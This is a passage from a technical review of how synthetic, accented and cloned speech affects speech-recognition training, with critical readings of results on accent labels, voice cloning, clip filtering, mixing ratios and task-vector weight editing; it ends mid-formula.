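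| Label | Speechify | ElevenLabs |
|---|---|---|
| American | 98% | 100% |
| British | 90% | 82% |
| Australian | 81% | 0% |
| African | 78% | 10% |
| Indian | 67% | 12% |

Listeners who disagreed with a voice's accent label mostly heard an American or British accent. A developer who relied on such labels could fill a training set with voices labeled Indian and still have mostly American speech. These voices date from 2024, so newer ones may be better.

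### How recognisers handle accented human speech

WildASR, a human speech benchmark by Tay and colleagues, includes 1,000 accented clips in English and 1,000 in Mandarin. The team describes the English accents as non-native, but Canadian and Australian speakers make up about a quarter of the set. The Mandarin clips come from different regions of China and exclude dialects such as Cantonese, which Mandarin speakers can't understand.

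| System | Accented English, word error rate | Regional Mandarin, character error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Scribe V1 | 2.2% | 37.9% |
| GPT-4o Transcribe | 2.6% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.0% | 62.5% |
| Whisper Large V3 | 4.1% | 51.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.0% | 49.9% |
| Nova 2 | 6.6% | 59.2% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 6.8% | 7.5% |

The seven systems handled accented English almost as well as the benchmark's undistorted read English, with average error rates of 4.3% and 4.1%. On regional Mandarin their average error rate was 44%, compared with 7.8% on undistorted read Mandarin. The accented and read clips are different recordings, so accent may not explain the whole difference.

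The two columns also use different units, with Mandarin errors counted in characters. Many Chinese words have two characters, so counting wrong words would probably make the Mandarin figures even higher.

Qwen2-Audio, from the Chinese company Alibaba, did far better on regional Mandarin than the others. Tay and colleagues attribute this to broader Chinese training data. If they are right, recognisers can learn these accents from suitable recordings.

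The individual Mandarin figures are uncertain because some systems' error rates depend on how the user words the request for a transcript. Across ten wordings, Gemini 2.5 Pro's error rate on regional Mandarin had a standard deviation of 13.7 percentage points, compared with at most 0.6 for English.

These results measure how well already trained recognisers cope with accents. Tay and colleagues did not train any recognisers, so their results don't show how training on synthetic speech affects them.

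### Making accented speech from ten recordings

Halychanskyi, Bozdag and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Synthetic Accented Speech for ASR Fine-Tuning*, did train recognisers on synthetic accented speech. They wanted a method for developers who have only a handful of accented recordings. Their TTS system had learned only from Standard American English, and they adapted it as follows:

1. Fine-tune the part of the TTS system that produces the spectrogram on ten sentences, about 36 seconds in all, from one speaker with the accent. From then on, the system speaks only in that person's voice.
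2. Take human recordings of an American speaker and measure the duration, pitch and energy of each phoneme.
3. Have a language model, GPT-5.1, change the phonemes to those that a speaker with the accent might use.
4. Synthesise the changed phonemes, keeping the American speaker's duration, pitch and energy wherever possible.
5. Fine-tune a recogniser on the synthetic clips and the original transcripts.

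In one example, the American speaker's "will" consists of a W, a short I and an L, which last about 116, 81 and 81 milliseconds. For Indian English, the language model changes the W to a V, which keeps the W's duration, pitch and energy because the word still has three phonemes. The transcript is still "will", so the recogniser can learn that this word may start with a V. But the rhythm, which is an important part of an Indian accent, remains American.

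Lertpetchpun and colleagues' rules make the opposite change, from V to W. Both changes are approximations, because many Indian speakers use a single sound between V and W.

The team fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0, an openly available recogniser, on 500 synthetic sentences. They tested it on 500 human recordings from each of three speakers per accent and averaged the results of seven training runs. The TTS system had learned the voice of the first speaker in each group.

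| Speaker | Before accent training | Synthetic, adapted voice only | Synthetic, with phoneme edits | Human recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian 1 | 25.4% | 19.6% | 18.9% | 12.2% |
| Indian 2 | 25.3% | 15.5% | 14.6% | 10.5% |
| Indian 3 | 26.1% | 17.4% | 17.1% | 11.4% |
| Korean 1 | 28.1% | 22.2% | 20.3% | 14.1% |
| Korean 2 | 20.5% | 15.3% | 13.2% | 11.6% |
| Korean 3 | 21.5% | 15.6% | 13.9% | 12.3% |

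On average, training on synthetic speech with phoneme edits gave 61% of the improvement that human recordings gave for Indian English, and 71% for Korean English. The word error rate ratios were about 1.5 and 1.2, respectively. The recogniser improved on all three speakers of each accent, so it had not just learned one person's voice.

Most of the improvement came without any phoneme edits. For Indian English, the adapted voice alone lowered the average WER by 8.1 points, and the edits lowered it by another 0.6. For Korean English, the figures were 5.7 and 1.9. The published table has no recogniser trained on speech from the American voice before it was adapted, so some of the improvement may come from training on this kind of sentence rather than on the accent.

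### Random changes of pronunciation

To find out whether the edits had to be realistic, the team compared them with random ones. A program replaced randomly chosen phonemes with other random phonemes. It changed the same share as the language model had, 19% for Indian English and 35% for Korean English.

The random edits made the speech hard to understand. A small version of Whisper had a WER of 47% on the Indian English clips, against 15% with the language model's edits, and 93% on the Korean English clips, against 34%. Yet the recogniser trained on random edits did almost as well on Indian English as the one trained on the language model's edits, and only modestly worse on Korean English.

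Even perfect edits would not have helped much more. For 96 sentences of Indian English, the team had labels of the phonemes that the speakers had really produced. They ran two oracle conditions, meaning tests that use correct answers a developer wouldn't normally have:

- **True phonemes, American prosody:** usually less than 1 point better than random edits, with almost no difference once the training set was larger.
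- **True phonemes and true prosody:** about 2 points better than random edits with the largest training set.

Halychanskyi and colleagues conclude that much of the benefit comes from varied pronunciation, whether or not it matches the accent. This is plausible because, if any phoneme in a word may be wrong, the recogniser has to use the sounds around it as well.

However, the random clips also used the adapted voice, which gave most of the improvement by itself. The comparison shows that the choice of edits mattered little, but is weaker evidence that random edits help. The team had also switched off SpecAugment, a common technique that hides random parts of the spectrogram during training, and the random phonemes may have provided some of its usual benefit.

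### When human recordings alone are better

The team also combined 500 synthetic sentences with different numbers of human ones. With three human sentences of Indian English, adding the synthetic speech lowered the WER from 19.5% to 16.8%. With five human sentences of Korean English, it lowered the WER from 20.4% to 15.8%.

The results also varied less between runs. With three human sentences, the WER depended heavily on which three the team chose, and its standard deviation was 3.1 points for Indian English and 2.7 for Korean English. Adding synthetic speech reduced these to 0.5 and 0.1.

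But human speech alone worked better than the mixture of human and synthetic speech once there were about 8 sentences of Indian English or about 25 of Korean English. That is about 30 and 90 seconds of speech respectively, assuming the same average length as the ten sentences used to adapt the voice. A developer with those ten Indian English recordings would probably do better to train the recogniser on them directly.

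Fewer than ten recordings per voice might be enough, since accent similarity and estimated naturalness hardly improved beyond three. The team did not report how the number of recordings affected the recogniser's errors.

With only eight human sentences, the synthetic sentences outnumber them by about 60 to 1, which may limit what the model learns from the human speech. No experiment gave the human sentences more weight, so a better mixture might stay useful for longer.

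### More speakers or more accents

Yong and colleagues studied which kinds of variety in training data help a speech recogniser handle accents missing from that data. They used only human speech. For English, they trained on American speakers and tested on people whose first language was Hindi, Korean, Mandarin, Spanish, Arabic or Vietnamese. For Spanish and Mandarin, they trained on one regional accent and tested on others.

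With the total amount of speech fixed, more speakers gave fewer errors:

| Language and total speech | 5 speakers | 10 speakers | 15 speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, 5 hours | 17.3% | 15.9% | 15.7% |
| Spanish, 5 hours | 7.8% | 7.5% | 7.2% |
| Mandarin, 2.5 hours | 60.3% | 51.6% | 39.9% |

More speech from a single person did not help with new accents. As the team increased one American speaker's recordings to 40 hours, the recogniser kept improving on American speech, but its character error rate on the non-native speakers stayed at about 20%.

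In one experiment, adding more accents to the training data hardly helped. Replacing up to four of the 20 American speakers with Irish, British, Canadian and New Zealand speakers first lowered the error rate on non-native speakers slightly, then raised it again. The test was limited because at least 16 speakers were still American and all the added accents were native. It doesn't show whether training on Indian English would help with Indian English.

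A TTS system can supply hundreds of voices cheaply, but they may not have the same effect as hundreds of human speakers. Two synthetic voices may differ mainly in pitch and timbre, whereas two Americans also differ in many small habits of pronunciation. Yong and colleagues did not test synthetic voices, so the question remains open.

### Generating accents by rule

Lertpetchpun and colleagues use accent rules that require no accented recordings. A program applies the rules to the phonemes of an English sentence, and Kokoro, a small multilingual TTS system, reads the result in the voice of a Spanish or Hindi speaker.

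Both the rules and the voice contributed to the accent. In a test with 14 listeners, the Spanish voice without rules sounded Spanish-accented in 7% of trials, and most listeners thought it was American. With the rules, it sounded Spanish-accented in 76%. The Hindi voice already sounded Indian in 79% of trials without rules. Adding the rules left that figure almost unchanged but made the accent sound stronger.

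For Spanish-accented English, the most important rule was to reduce the many English vowels to five. For Indian English, it was to curl the tongue back for T, D and R.

Whisper's word error rate rose on the accented speech, from 8.0% to 13.1% for the Spanish voice and from 8.4% to 24.2% for the Hindi voice. Some of these errors come from intentional pronunciation changes, such as "sink" for "think", so a developer who discarded every clip that Whisper got wrong would remove much of the accent.

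Lertpetchpun and colleagues did not train a recogniser on this speech. Random edits worked well for Halychanskyi and colleagues, so it would be worth comparing the rules with random changes before putting much effort into refining them.

### Whether cloned voices keep an accent

Another option is to clone the voices of people who have the accent, which works only if the clones keep it, as some do. *Activation Steering for Accent-Neutralized Zero-Shot Text-To-Speech* (Yang and Hansen, 2026) presents a method for removing copied accents. *Closed-Loop Dual-Reference Guidance for Accent Control in Cross-Lingual Voice Cloning* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that an accent often persists when a clone speaks another language. Its method reduced the traces of French in English speech by 73%, as measured by a program that identifies languages.

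Other clones seem to weaken the accent. In *Acoustic and Perceptual Differences Between Standard and Accented Speech*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used three commercial systems to clone the voices of 20 speakers of standard Mandarin and 20 speakers with heavy regional accents. With two of the systems, 67 listeners found that the accented speakers' clones resembled the originals less than the standard speakers' clones did. Clones were also easier to understand than the originals, especially when the original speaker had an accent. Both results fit a weakened accent, though the listeners did not rate accent directly.

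The team also compared the recordings using five kinds of speaker embeddings. After allowing for the normal variation in each person's speech, they found no difference in the embeddings between accented and standard speakers. A developer who checks clones only with speaker embeddings could therefore fail to notice that a clone has lost the speaker's accent.

In *CodecMOS-Accent*, Huang, Sanders and Cooper (2026) had listeners rate how well 15 openly available cloning systems preserved ten English accents. On a scale from 1 to 5, the systems scored between 3.36 and 4.48, against 4.68 for human recordings. CosyVoice 2 sounded more natural than the human recordings but scored only 4.10 for accent.

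Nineteen of the 25 listeners were American and may have missed mistakes in other accents. Zhong and colleagues instead asked Scottish and Australian listeners to judge clones of speakers from their own region. MaskGCT, the best system for accent in the test by Huang and colleagues, scored only about 2.5 for the two Scottish speakers and 2.9 and 3.2 for the Australians. F5-TTS scored about 2.0 for the Scottish speakers. A third system, which reconstructs a human recording instead of reading text, scored 3.9 and 3.6 for the same Scottish speakers, so harsh judging alone doesn't explain the low scores. The two studies used different speakers and instructions, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

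Michel and colleagues also played 26 people clones of their own voices. Eight said that Speechify had neutralised their accent, and five said it had given them the wrong one. With ElevenLabs, the more common complaint was an exaggerated accent. Clones often keep only part of an accent or change it. None of these studies trained a recogniser on the clones, so it is unclear how much these changes reduce their value as training data.

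### Naturalness scores and accented speech

Developers often use automatic naturalness scores to choose recordings for training. *How Should We Evaluate Naturalness for Synthetic Speech with a Foreign Accent?* (Onda, Fukayama and colleagues, 2026) found that UTMOS, a widely used scoring program, tends to give lower scores to Japanese speakers of English with stronger accents, even though all the recordings are of human speech. The tendency became stronger after the team removed background noise, so poor recording quality doesn't explain it.

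People have a similar bias. The team collected ratings from 160 native speakers of English and 160 of Japanese. The table shows their average ratings, from 1 to 5, of human recordings after noise removal.

| Question | Listeners' native language | American speakers | Japanese speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| How natural does it sound? | English | 4.28 | 2.75 |
| How natural does it sound? | Japanese | 4.23 | 3.33 |
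| How human-like does it sound? | English | 3.95 | 2.89 |
| How human-like does it sound? | Japanese | 4.00 | 3.65 |

Asking about human-likeness reduced the difference, as did choosing listeners who knew the accent, but neither removed it.

Automatic scores differ in how they respond to accents. A program called SSL-MOS also scored American speakers higher than Japanese ones, but among the Japanese speakers it gave higher scores to those with stronger accents. UTMOS scores don't always change with accent. When Lertpetchpun and colleagues applied their Spanish rules to an American voice, its UTMOS score stayed at about 4.4, while the listeners' average rating fell from 4.1 to 2.8.

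Keeping only recordings with high naturalness scores could remove many accented speakers. This is an inference, because Onda and colleagues warn that such scores may favour native accents but did not test filtering. If a filter scored their recordings exactly as the native English listeners rated naturalness, and kept those above 3.5, it would keep about 94% of the American recordings and 16% of the Japanese ones, assuming the ratings follow a bell curve.

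Filters that measure sound quality instead of naturalness may be less biased against accented speech. *Accent Vector* (2026), a study on generating accented speech, kept only recordings that scored above 3.4 on DNSMOS, a program that rates sound quality. In the recordings used by Onda and colleagues, the average DNSMOS score was 3.16 for Japanese speakers and 3.26 for Americans. Removing noise made the two averages nearly equal, so the difference came mostly from the recording conditions. Such a filter could still remove accented speech if that speech was recorded in noisier places.

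## Choosing voices, filtering recordings and mixing in human speech

Developers can also change the training recordings by adding voices, discarding faulty clips or mixing in human speech. New sentences and a few hours of human speech have brought some of the largest gains in published experiments. Extra voices help most when the synthetic speech has few voices to begin with. But adding synthetic speech to human speech can make a recogniser worse, especially one that already performs well in that language.

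### Which kinds of variety help

In *An Exhaustive Evaluation of TTS- and VC-based Data Augmentation for ASR*, Ogun, Colotte and Vincent (2025) varied one property of synthetic speech at a time. They started with 50 hours of human speech from 2,457 Common Voice volunteers, added 50 hours of other speech and trained a recogniser from scratch on the mixture. Most of the synthetic speech came from Glow-TTS.

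| Added to 50 hours of human speech | WER, Common Voice | WER, clean LibriSpeech |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.3% | 21.2% |
| Synthetic speech, same sentences and speakers | 43.4% | 20.3% |
| The same, with other speakers' timing | 43.0% | 20.5% |
| The same, with other speakers' pitch | 44.1% | 22.8% |
| The same, with noise and echo | 40.6% | 21.4% |
| Synthetic speech, new sentences | 42.8% | 18.7% |
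| New sentences and new speakers | 42.0% | 18.4% |
| The human recordings, converted to other voices | 47.0% | 23.0% |
| 50 more hours of human speech | 40.8% | 16.1% |

New sentences lowered the word error rate (WER) on both test sets. Adding noise and echo helped on Common Voice, which volunteers record on their own equipment, but not on clean audiobooks. Varying the pitch required a different version of Glow-TTS, whose speech was worse training data even with the speakers' own pitch (44.6% WER). The variation lowered the WER by half a point, which was not enough to make up the difference. Ogun and colleagues suspect that 2,457 human speakers already supply enough variety in pitch.

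The team also tried choosing the new sentences carefully. A program counted every pair of neighbouring phonemes in the text and compared two distributions with the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

KL = Σ P(d) · log( P(d) / Q(d) ),

where P(d) is the share of pair d in the sentences chosen so far and Q(d) is its share in the whole collection. The program repeatedly added whichever sentence made this number smallest. The WER on Common Voice fell from 42.8% with random sentences to 41.5%. But choosing 50 hours' worth took two days on a 40-core processor, and simply doubling the amount of random synthetic speech gave 41.0%.

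Adding more voices soon stopped helping. With 100 hours of synthetic speech, replacing the original 2,457 speakers with 2,457 new ones lowered the WER from 41.0% to 40.2%. With eight times as many new speakers, the WER returned to 41.0%, perhaps because each voice then read very few sentences.

Finally, the team combined everything that had helped. Fifty hours of human and 50 of synthetic speech gave a WER of 40.4% on Common Voice, slightly better than 100 hours of human speech. The mix had an advantage in this comparison because only the synthetic clips had added noise. On clean LibriSpeech, the 100 hours of human speech still gave a WER more than two points lower. The TTS system had also learned from 231 hours of human speech. Increasing the synthetic speech to 200 hours lowered the Common Voice WER to 37.1%, but 400 hours brought no further gain.

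A second recogniser, wav2vec 2.0, had already learned from a large amount of untranscribed speech. Adding 400 hours of varied synthetic speech with new sentences lowered its WER from 41.4% to 37.0%. With 400 hours of synthetic speech that reused the original sentences, the WER barely changed, at 41.3%, even though the voices, timing and noise varied.

### Converting one voice into another

Voice conversion changes the voice in a recording but keeps the words. Glow-TTS can do this because its decoder runs in both directions. It turns the recording's spectrogram into a hidden representation using a code for the original speaker, then turns that representation into a new spectrogram using another speaker's code.

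Converted human recordings were the least useful addition in the table above. They contained no new words, and the human speech already had thousands of voices.

Ozkose and Haznedaroglu (2026), in *Enhancing Speech Recognition through Text-to-Speech and Voice Conversion Augmentation*, started from a much narrower set. They had a commercial TTS system read 20 hours of Turkish bank-call transcripts in just two voices. Three programs then converted the clips to the voices of LibriSpeech speakers. A recogniser first trained on English learned Turkish from each version:

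| Training speech, 20 hours | WER on human calls |
|---|---|
| Human calls | 34.4% |
| Synthetic, two voices | 97.1% |
| Converted with kNN-VC | 83.1% |
| Converted with Vec2Wav2 | 78.4% |
| Converted with Seed-VC | 75.5% |

Voice conversion helped a lot here, but the recogniser still got three words in four wrong, too many to be useful. The target voices came from English audiobooks, and conversion did not account for the effects of the phone line. The paper reports 1,281 target voices, but that number is uncertain. The procedure converted 100 clips at a time to one voice, so 1,281 voices would require 128,100 clips, which would fit into 20 hours only if each lasted about half a second.

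The two studies are compatible if conversion mainly makes up for missing voices, though it may not help every small set of voices. Ibaraki and Chiang (2026), in *Error Rate is Not Enough*, had only five synthetic voices for four languages with little recorded speech, and they report that conversion did not help.

### Cloning children's voices

Cloning can supply voices like those of the people a recogniser will serve. Children are an obvious case, because recordings of them are scarce and standard TTS voices are adult. *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR*, a November 2026 study from a Fraunhofer institute in Germany, tested this with two collections of English. In one, children aged 7 to 12 tell stories from pictures. In the other, pupils in grades 3 to 5 talk with a science tutor. The researchers proceeded as follows:

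1. Choose 80 children from a collection's training set and take one recording of each, as close to four seconds long as possible.
2. Remove "um" and similar fillers from the transcripts, along with duplicates and sentences of more than 30 words.
3. Have OmniVoice, a cloning system that covers more than 600 languages, read 200 sentences in each child's voice.
4. Discard clips with an impossible speaking rate (below 20 or above 600 words per minute) or a word repeated ten times in a row.
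5. Fine-tune Whisper-small on the rest.

The table shows WERs on human recordings of children whose voices the team had not used in training.

| Training speech | WER, stories | WER, science lessons |
|---|---|---|
| None (Whisper as released) | 19.8% | 22.2% |
| Human stories | 8.8% | 21.7% |
| Synthetic stories | 16.4% | 21.0% |
| Human and synthetic stories | 9.2% | 20.6% |
| Story text in the science pupils' voices | 17.7% | 21.7% |
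| Science text in the storytellers' voices | 24.5% | 20.6% |
| All human and synthetic speech from both | 8.5% | 14.8% |

Synthetic speech alone gave about 30% of the improvement that human speech gave on the stories, and adding it to the human recordings made no clear difference. The text mattered more than the voices. Training Whisper on science text in the storytellers' voices made it worse at transcribing stories than before training.

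The study gives a margin for each WER, such as ±0.8 points for the human stories. These margins come from bootstrapping, in which a program recalculates the WER 1,000 times, each time on clips drawn at random, with repeats, from the test set. They indicate how much a result depends on the choice of test clips. They don't cover how much it would change if someone trained the same recogniser again, which the researchers did not set out to measure.

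Three conditions in the paper's tables appear to use the same training data, 80 voices with 200 sentences each from the full set of stories. Their WERs were 16.4%, 17.0% and 17.0% on stories, and 21.0%, 21.3% and 22.1% on science lessons. If these are repeated runs, chance alone can shift a result by about one percentage point.

Many of the differences in the study's finer comparisons are no larger than the apparent spread between runs. With the number of clips fixed, increasing the number of voices from 5 to 40 lowered the WER on science lessons from 22.6% to 20.8%, which is probably a real effect, and 80 voices brought no further gain. Using eight children's voices for each sentence instead of one lowered the WER from 20.9% to 19.8%. The researchers conclude that several readings of the same sentence help more than new sentences do, but this difference is about the size of the spread between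 runs.

That conclusion also conflicts with the results on new text. Ogun and colleagues gained much more from new sentences than from new readings. Ibaraki and Chiang varied the share of words replaced in each sentence, and re-reading the original text, with no words replaced, never gave the best results on their validation recordings. One likely reason is that Whisper had learned a great deal of English from its training transcripts before fine-tuning, while the recognisers in the other two studies had to learn from the fine-tuning text how words are spelled and combined.

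### Writing and voicing whole conversations

*Efficient ASR Training with Conversations that Never Happened* (Gedeon and Mihajlik, 2026) used a language model to write new text for synthetic Hungarian speech. The model first generated a topic and a set of speakers, each with an age, gender, occupation and role, and then wrote their dialogue. The text-to-speech model XTTS synthesized each turn in a voice cloned from a real speaker of the same gender and the closest available age.

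A third program placed the turns on a timeline:

start of turn = start of previous turn + its length + gap.

It drew each gap between speakers at random from a distribution based on human conversations. If the first speaker talks for 3 seconds and the gap is −0.4 seconds, the second speaker starts at 2.6 seconds and the two overlap, as people often do.

The team started from an English recogniser and trained it on 67 hours of human Hungarian conversation plus different additions. The multi-speaker word error rate (WER) used here joins each speaker's words together and matches the speakers in the transcript to the real ones in whichever way gives the fewest errors.

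| Added to 67 hours of human conversation | Hours added | WER |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 20.44% |
| Dialogues by GPT | 146 | 17.75% |
| GPT and Claude | 273 | 16.96% |
| GPT, Claude and Qwen | 346 | 16.86% |
| GPT, Claude, Qwen and Grok | 427 | 16.65% |
| The same four and Gemini | 512 | 16.68% |
| Conversations assembled from human recordings | 209 | 17.64% |
| Four language models and assembled human recordings | 636 | 15.40% |

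Combining four text generators gave 1.1 points more than GPT alone, but used almost three times as much audio. No run used 427 hours of GPT dialogues, so adding more GPT dialogues might have helped as much.

A test with a fixed total of 500 conversations comes closer to isolating the effect of combining generators. The best pair, GPT and Claude, had a WER of 17.56%, against 17.75% for GPT alone, and mixtures of three or more did worse than GPT alone. The 0.19-point gain is doubtful because the team picked the best of ten pairs by their scores on the test recordings, so luck probably contributed to the winning score.

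The gain from synthetic conversations as a whole is much larger and more certain. The text from all five generators cost about $22 in total. The model in the last row of the table had a lower WER than a Hungarian recogniser trained on 2,700 hours of human speech, which scored 16.27%. However, that recogniser was trained largely on other kinds of speech, such as broadcast news, and not on this collection.

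The assembled recordings consist of separate human utterances rearranged into imitation dialogues. Training on 209 hours of them helped slightly more than training on 146 hours of GPT dialogues did. A developer who has human recordings of single speakers can make such dialogues without synthesising anything.

### Filtering out bad clips

TTS systems sometimes skip, repeat or invent words, so the transcript no longer matches the audio. In *Towards Improved Speech Recognition through Optimized Synthetic Data Generation*, Perrin and Boulianne (2025) compared two ways of detecting clips with these errors. They synthesised Québec French speech from the transcripts of a public inquiry, using a version of XTTS they had fine-tuned on 12 hours of local speech.

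The first filter compared the length of each clip with that of the human recording of the same sentence, and caught only badly broken clips. The second used Whisper to transcribe each clip, and if more than 20% of the words were wrong, the TTS system tried again, up to ten times. On one set of synthetic clips, a separate recogniser trained on human speech had a word error rate of 21.9% without a filter, 21.7% at best with the length filter and 19.5% with the Whisper filter.

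This shows that the verifier removed clips that are hard to transcribe, which it would do almost by design. Perrin and Boulianne did not train separate recognisers on filtered and unfiltered speech, so their experiments don't show how much the filter helped recognition.

Their results also show that clearer synthetic speech can be worse training data. Speech made at a temperature of 0.1 was easier to transcribe than speech made at 0.65, where temperature controls how much randomness the TTS system uses. But on one group of women's recordings, the recogniser trained on the clearer speech had a WER of 38.4%, against 26.0% for the one trained on the 0.65 speech. On the men's recordings in the same set, the figures were 29.3% and 27.4%. A strict verifier could also make training data worse by rejecting fast speech along with faulty speech.

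Selecting the most useful clips is harder than rejecting broken ones. Kumar and colleagues selected 25 of their 54 hours of synthetic bank calls in several ways and trained a recogniser on each selection, without any human calls. Random selection gave a WER of 22.1%, selecting for variety of voices gave 22.3%, and favouring clips that the recogniser transcribed least consistently gave 25.5%. When they selected only one hour, a rule that favoured acoustic variety gave 59.7%, against 40.2% for random selection, apparently because it picked the strangest clips.

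### Closed loops

A recogniser and a TTS system can also train each other. Chou, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *A Self-Refining Framework for Enhancing ASR Using TTS-Synthesized Data*, describe such a loop for Taiwanese Mandarin, including speech that switches between Mandarin and English:

1. A recogniser, Whisper large-v2, transcribes recordings that have no transcripts.
2. A TTS system learns from the recordings and these automatic transcripts.
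3. The TTS system reads text from the web in more than 200 voices, producing 10,000 hours of speech.
4. A small Whisper model transcribes the clips. A program discards each clip whose phonemes differ too much from its text, which leaves 4,000 hours.
5. Software joins short clips into 30-second ones, some of them alternating between languages, and adds noise.
6. The original recogniser trains on the result.

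The loop can teach Whisper more than its own mistakes because the text in step 3 comes from people, so it is correct even if some automatic transcripts were not. This matters in Mandarin, where many words sound alike. If Whisper writes the wrong one of two identical-sounding words, the TTS system still learns the right sound, and the recogniser is later trained on that sound with the right word. The filter compares phonemes for the same reason, so it does not penalise a clip for a harmless mix-up between such words.

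The improved recogniser, Twister, made fewer errors on most test sets, but the gains were uneven. The table shows character error rates for Mandarin and word error rates for English.

| Test recordings | Whisper large-v2 | Twister |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed-language sentences, synthetic | 29.5% | 13.0% |
| Mixed-language conversation | 21.0% | 16.4% |
| Mandarin, read by volunteers | 9.8% | 8.0% |
| Mandarin conversation | 17.5% | 16.0% |
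| Talk shows and comedy | 29.2% | 27.6% |
| General topics | 11.5% | 11.4% |
| Online courses | 9.5% | 9.9% |

The largest improvement was on test sentences generated by another TTS system. Part of the gain on Mandarin came from language detection. When the team told the original Whisper that the conversations were in Mandarin, its error rate fell to 13.8%, lower than Twister's.

The loop was also not entirely closed, because the final training set included transcribed human English speech and 11 hours of transcribed human lectures in mixed language. The team ran the loop only once, so the results don't show whether a second round would add to the improvement or compound the errors.

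### When synthetic speech dilutes human speech

If training draws clips at random from H hours of human and S hours of synthetic speech, the loss it minimises is roughly

L = (H · L_human + S · L_synthetic) / (H + S).

With 10 hours of human speech and 350 hours of synthetic speech, human recordings make up less than 3% of the training data. The recogniser therefore adapts mostly to synthetic speech, including whatever is unnatural about it.

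Perrin and Boulianne tested this mixture on two recognisers. The first, trained from scratch, had a WER of 82.1% with the 10 hours of human speech alone and 25.2% with the synthetic speech added. The second, Whisper-medium, had a WER of 10.2% before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on the 10 hours of human speech lowered that to 8.0%, but the mixture lowered it only to 9.5%, and 360 hours of synthetic speech alone raised it to 14.8%.

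Other studies fit the same pattern fairly well:

| Study | Recogniser before training | Human hours | Synthetic hours | WER, human only | WER, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perrin and Boulianne | Untrained | 10 | 350 | 82.1% | 25.2% |
| Ogun and colleagues | Untrained | 50 | 200 | 46.3% | 37.1% |
| Gedeon and Mihajlik | Trained on English only | 67 | 427 | 20.4% | 16.7% |
| Children's stories | Whisper-small | 9.5 | 17 | 8.8% | 9.2% |
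| Perrin and Boulianne | Whisper-medium | 10 | 350 | 8.0% | 9.5% |
| Kumar and colleagues | Trained on English audiobooks | 54 | 54 | 10.8% | 12.6% |

The first three recognisers still had to learn the language, and synthetic speech added words and pronunciations that were missing from the human recordings. The last three had already learned the language and mainly had to adapt to particular speakers and recording conditions, which synthetic speech represents poorly.

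The pattern has exceptions. Labrak and colleagues improved a recogniser for bank calls by training it on synthetic calls with echo as well as all of their human calls. Synthetic speech can also help a well-trained recogniser when human speech is extremely scarce, as it did for Halychanskyi and colleagues, who had only a handful of accented human sentences.

Kumar and colleagues varied the amounts of both human and synthetic speech, using a training method based on reinforcement learning. When they added one hour of synthetic calls to one hour of human calls, the WER was 24.6%. It fell to 16.8% with 25 hours of synthetic calls, but was 20.3% with 54. Without any human calls, the WER was 22.1% with either 25 or 54 hours of synthetic calls. The extra synthetic speech was therefore not harmful on its own, and probably raised the WER in the mixed set by diluting the hour of human speech. However,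 each figure comes from a single run.

Adding human speech lowered the WER far more than adding synthetic speech did. With 54 hours of synthetic speech, increasing the human speech from one hour to five lowered the WER from 20.3% to 15.5%. Another five hours lowered it to 14.0%, and the next 44 lowered it only to 12.6%.

Too much synthetic speech can also hurt when the training data contains no human speech. In *Synthetic Data Domain Adaptation for ASR* (2026), a recogniser for air-traffic radio trained only on synthetic speech had a WER of 51.4% with 10 hours, 47.1% with 50 or 100, and 48.5% with 200. The team had ranked the generated sentences partly by the variety of their words, so the larger sets may have contained worse text.

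### Choosing a ratio with a small validation set

*Training Neural Speech Recognition Systems with Synthetic Speech Augmentation* (2018) already advised developers to combine the two kinds of speech "in the correct ratio". No single ratio has turned out to be correct. Ibaraki and Chiang tested from one to five parts synthetic speech for each part human, and the best choice varied from one to three between languages and ways of generating text. The best mixture in Kumar's tests with one human hour was 25 to 1. A developer has to find the ratio by experiment, which takes a modest amount of human speech:

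1. **Set aside two groups of human recordings** from the intended use, one for validation and one for a final test. Neither should contain synthetic speech or, if possible, speakers from the training set.
2. **Keep all the remaining human speech in every training run** and vary only the synthetic part. Include a run with none, then try, for example, 1, 3, 10 and 25 hours of synthetic speech per human hour.
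3. **Save the recogniser at regular intervals** and keep the version with the lowest validation WER. Mixtures may need longer training. In the airport-radio study by Park and Yang, the best version came after 100 steps with human speech only and after 350 with 30% synthetic speech.
4. **Repeat the best mixture and the human-only run** with several random seeds.
5. **Use the test recordings once**, at the end, because a ratio chosen for its validation score will look slightly too good on those recordings.

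Park and Yang's validation set had 145 radio messages, under nine minutes of speech. A set that small can reveal only large differences. Their similarly sized test set had 1,828 words. If each word had an independent 24% chance of being wrong, the measured WER would typically be off by one point and sometimes by two. Real errors cluster in difficult clips, which increases the uncertainty. Comparing two recognisers on the same clips reduces it, because difficult clips affect both.

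Repeated runs matter just as much. Park and Yang's single runs favored 30% synthetic speech, with a WER of 21.9% against 24.2% for either 50% or 70%. But in their five repeated comparisons, the mixture's average advantage over human speech alone was 0.9 points, with a standard deviation of 1.4. If such differences follow a bell curve, the true average benefit could be anywhere from about −0.8 to 2.6 points, so a developer could not be sure that adding any synthetic speech helped.

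## Changing the training procedure or the model's weights

Developers can also keep the same synthetic recordings and change how a recogniser learns from them. Some methods edit the recogniser's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Others process human and synthetic speech separately inside the network, train in stages, or skip audio and train on text. One of the largest gains came from reinforcement learning, which lowered the word error rate (WER) on bank calls from 36.7% to 22.1% with the same synthetic speech. Most of these methods need a lot of human speech, but none of it has to come from the new application.

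### Adding the difference between two models

Suppose a company has recordings of people asking for music (the source domain) and wants its recogniser to handle questions about the weather (the target domain), for which it has only text. *Task Arithmetic can Mitigate Synthetic-to-Real Gap in Automatic Speech Recognition* (Su, Farn and colleagues, 2024) proposed a method called SYN2REAL for this situation.

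1. Fine-tune one copy of the recogniser on the human music recordings.
2. Fine-tune a second copy on synthetic speech from the same domain.
3. Subtract the second copy's weights from the first copy's. The result is called a task vector.
4. Fine-tune a third copy on synthetic weather questions, and add a fraction of the task vector to its weights.

If θ stands for all the weights of a model,

τ = θ(source, human) − θ(source, synthetic)

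θ(new) = θ(target, synthetic) + λ · τ

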